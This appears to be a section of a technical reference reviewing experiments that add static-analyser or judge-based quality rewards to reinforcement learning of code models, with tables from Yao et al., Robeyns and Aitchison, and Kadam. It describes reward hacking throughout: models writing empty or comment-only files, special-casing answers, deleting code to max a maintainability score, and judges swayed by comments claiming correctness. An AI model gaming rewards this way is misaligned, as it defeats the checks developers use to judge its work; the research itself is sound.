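A quality reward is worth its risks only if the code improves by some measure other than the reward. Few experiments have tested this, and the best documented ones scored quality with static analysers instead of language-model judges. Static analysers are programs that check code against fixed rules without running it, such as whether every function declares its return type. The SWE-RM experiment did add a language model's score to the test result, but its benchmarks counted solved tasks and did not measure code quality.

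### A type checker in the reward

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a reward called REAL. The reward averages the share of tests the code passes and an analyser score, which is 1 if the analyser finds no defect and 0 otherwise. Code that does not run gets −1.

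For security tasks, the researchers wrote their own analyser, which traces whether user text can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without first being made safe. For general programming tasks, they used MyPy, an existing tool that reports missing type declarations and operations on the wrong types.

They also trained the same models with each half of the reward alone. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on new tasks, in per cent. "Clean" means the analyser found no problems. The programming tasks come from APPS+, and the database tasks come from SafeSQL, a set of 85 test problems about queries that an attacker could hijack.

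| Reward | APPS+: passes tests | APPS+: clean | APPS+: both | SafeSQL: passes tests | SafeSQL: clean | SafeSQL: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Analyser only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Tests and analyser | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |

The most worrying row is the one for tests alone, where the model wrote safe database queries 88% of the time before training and 6% after. An unsafe query, built by pasting the user's text straight into it, still returns the right results for ordinary input, so the tests presumably didn't penalise this shortcut. Adding the analyser removed the problem but lowered the share of tests passed by about one percentage point.

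The analyser alone was a poor reward for small models. In early experiments on a different security dataset, the model learned to write empty files or only comments, since a file with no code has no defects. The −1 for code that fails to run would not prevent this, because an empty file runs without error. In the later comparison, training with the analyser alone cut the smallest model's pass rate on APPS+ from 20% to 4%, while 99.8% of its programs were clean. The largest model lost only 2.5 points, so such rewards don't always lead to trivial code.

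It is less clear how much better the clean programs were. The tools that set the reward also measured the result, so the rise from 16% to 92% on APPS+ shows mainly that the model learned to satisfy MyPy. This is easy to do without improving the code in any way that matters to a maintainer. Take the `to_seconds` solutions from the beginning of this reference. The lookup table needs only a slightly longer first line to pass the type check:

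```python
def to_seconds(text: str) -> int:
    return {"45s": 45, "2m": 120, "1h30m": 5400}.get(text, 0)
```

The special-cased solution declares its types and passes all the visible tests, so it earns the full reward of 1. The general solution, which declares no types, earns 0.5. An analyser of this kind has no rule against special-casing, so the combined reward would be higher for the special-cased solution until the policy learned to declare types in both.

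### A hundred checks and a blind comparison

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a much broader analyser and had people look at the results. Their library combines existing tools with checks they wrote themselves. It looks for overly complex functions, unused code, missing documentation, poor names, insecure calls, careless error handling, wasteful loops and type errors. Each finding has a weight according to its severity, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the sum of the weights, the quality score is

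Q = 1 / (1 + W)

The reward for a solution is 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × Q, where correctness is the share of tests passed and format measures whether the answer contains one properly marked block of code.

These weights are risky because failing code can score higher than passing code. By this formula, two low-severity findings, such as an unused import and a missing description, lower Q from 1 to 0.33. A correctly formatted solution that passes every test but has these two findings earns 0.67, while one that has no findings but fails every test earns 0.70. This can happen whenever quality has more weight than correctness, and here it has 1.67 times as much.

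The researchers trained three small models with and without the quality term, using 200 Python problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the average scores on held-out problems.

| Model | Quality, without → with the quality reward | Correctness, without → with the quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
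| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but OLMo's correctness fell by more than a quarter. When a model rarely passes the tests, most of the variation in its reward comes from the analyser, which may be why the weakest model lost the most. REAL's smallest model had a similar loss on one set of security tasks, passing 73% with the test reward alone and 59% with the combined reward. On APPS+, however, the same model passed more tests with the combined reward, so a model's weakness alone does not explain these losses.

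To check whether the models had merely learned to score well on the analyser, the researchers showed annotators pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which they thought was higher quality. The annotators chose the solution from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% confidence interval 72% to 84%).

This is the best direct evidence that a quality reward can produce code that people prefer. The preferred Qwen model's test pass rate was also 12 percentage points higher, so correctness could explain part of the preference, but not most of it. If annotators always chose the working solution when only one worked, and otherwise chose at random, a 12-point advantage would give a preference of about 56%.

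It is unclear what the annotators were responding to. In the example that Robeyns and Aitchison print, the preferred solution has type declarations and no unused import. The analyser rewards both features, which are visible at a glance. Someone who has to change the code six months later might care more about how it is organised. The annotators also compared only the Qwen models, which had the largest gains in quality and correctness.

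The model trained with the quality reward wrote shorter solutions on average than the control, whereas the web pages kept growing under static judges. An analyser that only subtracts points for faults doesn't reward extra code, and each added line gives it another chance to find a fault.

### What analysers can and cannot tell us about judges

Neither trial used a language-model judge to set the reward. The results show that a policy responds quickly to a quality signal, and that tests can stop it from raising its quality score without solving the task. Both findings probably apply to judges too. The trials also show that training on tests alone can worsen an aspect of quality that nobody measures, which strengthens the case for adding some quality signal.

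They don't show whether a judge would do better or worse than an analyser. A judge can recognise special-casing, which none of the analysers' listed checks covers, and it probably wouldn't give an empty file full marks for generality. But comments that call the code correct have swayed judges, while they have no effect on a type checker. An analyser's blind spots are also fixed and can be worked out from its list of rules, whereas a judge's have to be discovered.

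In one experiment, a judge did supply the training signal. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) describes CodeUltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-3.5 rated answers from 14 language models on five coding preferences. Training a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model on these ratings raised its score for complexity and efficiency from 6.16 to 7.89, and its pass rate on a correctness benchmark from 37.9% to 43.1%. But GPT-3.5 also gave the complexity and efficiency scores, and the improvement was smaller when GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers instead.

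The ratings were also fixed in advance, so the model had much less opportunity to exploit GPT-3.5 than it would have had in reinforcement learning.

### What 628 studies measured

Kadam's article is the broadest review of attempts to improve model-written code. It covers 628 studies of readability, maintainability, speed, and security, published between July 2021 and October 2026. Kadam, who works at the software company Cerby, is the only author. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies and extracted the data, and Kadam reviewed the model's decisions.

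A second person independently repeated a sample of the work and agreed with 80% of the model's decisions about which full papers to include and 79% of its readings of whether a technique had helped or harmed. Kadam could not obtain the full text of 687 of the 1,777 reports sought. The review's exact counts are therefore less reliable than the large differences it found.

Apart from correctness, only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Among the 124 studies that trained a model, 15 did. A method that makes code more secure may also make it harder to read, and most studies did not check for such side effects.

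Where researchers did check, they often found that a single automatic score was easy to satisfy without improving the code. In one study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that a security analyser had passed. In another, a language model deleted the code it was meant to improve, and the empty result received a perfect score on the Maintainability Index, a formula based on length and complexity. The PurpCode paper, which presents a security training method, reports that a model rewarded only for avoiding insecure code can learn to write no code.

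The measures of code quality are also in doubt. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human- and AI-written functions, complexity measures added little information beyond function length. Language-model judges are not necessarily better. On the CoReEval benchmark, their readability scores had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings for Java and only 0.02 for Python, where 0 means no relationship. An older statistical model reached 0.31 on the Java code.

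Kadam's own judge agreed with people much better. Claude Opus 5.5 rated code from 1 to 5 with an adjustment for length, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's on a sample of 440 programs. The ratings of a second person, who scored 383 of them, had a correlation of only 0.66 with Kadam's. The judge's closer agreement is a little suspicious. Kadam ran the study and set up the judge, so its ratings may reflect a view of good code that other programmers do not share. A judge's agreement with people evidently depends on the people, the code and the scoring instructions, so a developer cannot rely on a figure from somebody else's benchmark.

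Kadam also describes Themis (not the test-generation framework of the same name), a family of code reward models that comes closest to the judge this reference is about. Its developers trained the models on criteria including readability and maintainability, because existing reward models were of little use beyond correctness. A developer could put such a model's score directly into the reward, but Kadam found no well-documented study that had used this kind of model as the reward in reinforcement learning and then measured readability or maintainability with independent instruments.

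### Four attempts for the price of four

Many techniques for improving code call the model several times, for example to write a program, criticise it and revise it. Comparing the result with a single attempt is unfair, because simply making several attempts will also sometimes produce a better program.

The fair baseline for a system of critics and revisers is best-of-n, in which the model writes n independent solutions, a program discards those that fail the available tests, and a ranking rule picks the best of the rest. Suppose that 30% of a model's solutions are both correct and free of warnings, and that the ranking rule can identify them. With four attempts, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A system of critics and revisers that succeeds 70% of the time with four calls would therefore be worse than best-of-four, even though 70% looks like a large improvement over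 the 30% success rate of a single attempt.

Kadam compared 66 published techniques with a single attempt and with best-of-n on one model, Gemma 4 31B, ranking the samples by the number and severity of analyser warnings. By simple averages, 51 of the 66 beat a single attempt on every quality they targeted. Against best-of-n with about four samples, only one technique was better on its main measure by more than the 95% margin of error, and 22 were worse. Chance would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons, so the single win is little evidence that the technique is better than best-of-n.

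Best-of-n sampling is less clearly the right baseline for methods that train the model. Most of the ten training techniques in the comparison need only one call per task once training is over. None of them beat four samples on every targeted measure, but three beat two samples, and seven beat a single attempt. A trained model that matches four samples with one call saves three calls per task. The natural control for a quality reward is therefore the same training without that reward, while comparing the trained model with best-of-n tests whether the training was worth doing.

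In a more detailed comparison on four models, Kadam also tested a loop in which a model revises its code after seeing the analyser's warnings. This produced roughly half as many maintainability warnings as best-of-four. But the Claude judge rated the revised code lower than best-of-four's on all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points on the five-point scale, and a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated it lower on three. Human raters also scored it slightly lower, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The Claude judge still rated the revised code above a single attempt on three of the four models.

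### Training on tests and warnings together

The same study includes a trial similar to the two from 2025, with better measures of the result. Kadam used GRPO to train two Gemma 4 models on a reward for passing the tests with no analyser warnings. Each trained model then made four attempts per task. The table compares the trained models with the originals, which also made four attempts per task under the same ranking rule.

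| Measure | 31B, original → trained | 26B, original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 19.2 → 12.9 | 20.7 → 14.0 |
| Cognitive complexity per function (lower is better) | 8.9 → 8.4 | 9.9 → 9.4 |
| Claude judge, 1 to 5 | 4.48 → 4.51 | 4.27 → 4.44 |
| HumanEval+, short problems, % solved | 94.0 → 88.3 | 86.4 → 92.9 |
| Recent contest problems, % solved | 29.1 → 28.1 | 24.1 → 22.8 |

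Warnings fell by about a third for both models, as expected, because they were part of the reward. Cognitive complexity, a measure of nesting and jumps in a program's logic, changed by less than the margin of error. The Claude judge's scores showed a real improvement for the 26B model but none for the 31B model, and the second judge's scores also showed an improvement for only one of the two. People rated the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on average, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero.

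On HumanEval+, an old benchmark whose problems the models have probably seen before, correctness improved for one model and declined for the other. On contest problems published after the models' training data ended, neither model's score changed by more than the margin of error, so the combined reward did not clearly harm their ability to solve new problems. It also did not lead the models to write empty programs.

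A policy trained on tests and warnings wrote code that triggered far fewer warnings but was at most slightly better by other measures. Kadam did not train a model on tests alone, so the small gain in the judge's rating might have come from additional training on working programs rather than from the analyser.

Apparent gains in code quality may also come from greater capability. Across 13 current models, those that solved more contest problems also wrote code with fewer warnings and higher judge ratings. A reward that only made a model a better programmer might therefore seem to improve its style. This does not happen automatically, though. In REAL, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more tasks after training with tests alone, but its code became no cleaner on one dataset and much less safe on the other.

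### Code that somebody has to extend

Maintainability concerns what happens when code changes, and none of these trials changed the code. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark that Kadam's review covers, has agents write a program and then repeatedly extend it to meet new requirements. After each extension, it measures verbosity and "structural erosion", a decline in how well the code is organised.

In sessions with 15 agents, erosion increased during 77% of the sessions. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source Python projects. The best agent met all the requirements at only 14.8% of the checkpoints.

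Asking the agents for good code lowered verbosity and erosion at the start, but both then grew as fast as they did without the instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent begins with 40 redundant lines, or 20 if its instructions ask for clean code, and adds 10 with every extension. After six extensions, the totals are 100 and 80, so the instruction has delayed the growth by two extensions without slowing it.

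One plausible explanation is that the instruction affects how an agent writes new code, while the decline comes from leaving old code alone. For example, suppose `to_seconds` has separate branches for hours, minutes and seconds, and the next request is to support days. Copying the hours branch is quick and passes the tests. Replacing all the branches with one table of units is better in the long run, but it requires editing working code and risks a failure. If the agent then adds weeks, months and years the same way it added days, the function ends up with seven nearly identical branches, even though each step looked reasonable.

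Asking for quality did not help much in other settings either. In Kadam's comparison, adding a quality instruction to the prompt increased maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines for all four models when each made a single attempt. When Yao and colleagues asked their untrained 7-billion-parameter model for maintainable code, the share of programs without type errors rose only from 16% to 23%.

A judge that grades each finished solution could have the same limitation. It would reward a tidy starting point, and each extension might look like a small, readable addition to an already repetitive program. To slow the decline, training would probably have to include long series of extensions and base the grade on the whole program at the end.

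MaintainCoder, another system in Kadam's review, has several agents agree on a program's structure before one of them writes it. To test the result, its developers changed the requirements and measured whether a model could adapt the program. The share of problems solved after the change, with up to five attempts, rose from 59.5% to 62.5%. Some competing systems scored well on the Maintainability Index but did worse once the requirements changed. Since a formula can rate code as maintainable even though it is hard to maintain, it is worth measuring the effect of changes directly.

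### The missing experiment

Each of the three training trials has some of the parts needed to find out whether a judge's reward improves code.

| Trial | Control trained on tests alone | Reward from a judge | Blind human ratings | Later changes to the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Robeyns and Aitchison | yes | no | yes, for one model | no |
| Kadam | no | no | yes, partly by colleagues | no |

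A suitable experiment would train the same starting model on the same tasks in three ways: with tests alone, with tests plus a judge, and with tests plus an analyser. The experiment needs the analyser group because analysers are fast and use little compute. Robeyns and Aitchison's library takes less than a second per solution, so training with a judge would have to produce noticeably better code to justify the extra time and compute.

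The judge and the analyser should enter the reward in the same way, for instance through a gate, and their scores need a similar spread. Otherwise the experiment will partly compare their weights rather than the signals themselves. Dividing by the standard deviation would hide a difference in weight in only some groups of solutions, so leaving that step out would be simpler.

Each kind of training needs several runs. In the experiments on penalties for hacking, the results looked more promising with three runs per setting than with ten, although the setups also differed. The researchers should save solutions throughout training, because a policy may improve at first and later start to exploit the judge.

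Held-out tests, run in a clean copy of each project, would show whether the policies still solve the tasks. The training judge's scores are worth recording only to see whether they keep rising after the other measures stop improving.

The human ratings should come from the projects' maintainers, who would compare two solutions to the same task without knowing how either model was trained. Both solutions should have passed the held-out tests, so that the maintainers are not just choosing the one that works. The researchers would also need to report code length. Kadam found no study of code that separates a reward's effect on quality from its effect on length.

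About 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference for one kind of training. Comparing every group with every other would take about 600 pairs, which is more than the 343 patches that four maintainers read for METR's study, but still feasible. The pairs should come from all the training runs, because 200 pairs from a single run might show only that one run went well.

The last measure would be how easily the code can be changed. Before training, the researchers would write a series of new requirements for each task, with tests for each one. A separate model, the same for all three groups, would then implement them in order. For `to_seconds`, the series might be to support days, then reject malformed input, then handle negative durations. The researchers would measure how often the changes succeed, how often they break something that used to work, and how many lines each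 one touches.

`to_seconds` is too small for this. A capable model would discard the lookup table and quickly rewrite the whole function, so the bad code would not be a disadvantage. The programs have to be too large to rewrite practically, or the researchers have to limit how much the model may edit.

Another useful experiment would be to give the model trained on tests alone four attempts per task and let the judge choose one. If the chosen code were as good as a single attempt by the model trained with the judge, a developer could get the same benefit without training against the judge, and would avoid much of the risk that the model learns to exploit the judge.

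Training can be affordable at a modest scale. Kadam paid $5,900 in fine-tuning charges for all the models trained in the study, most of them on short, self-contained problems. Training on whole repositories would cost considerably more, and the maintainers' time might still be the hardest part to obtain.
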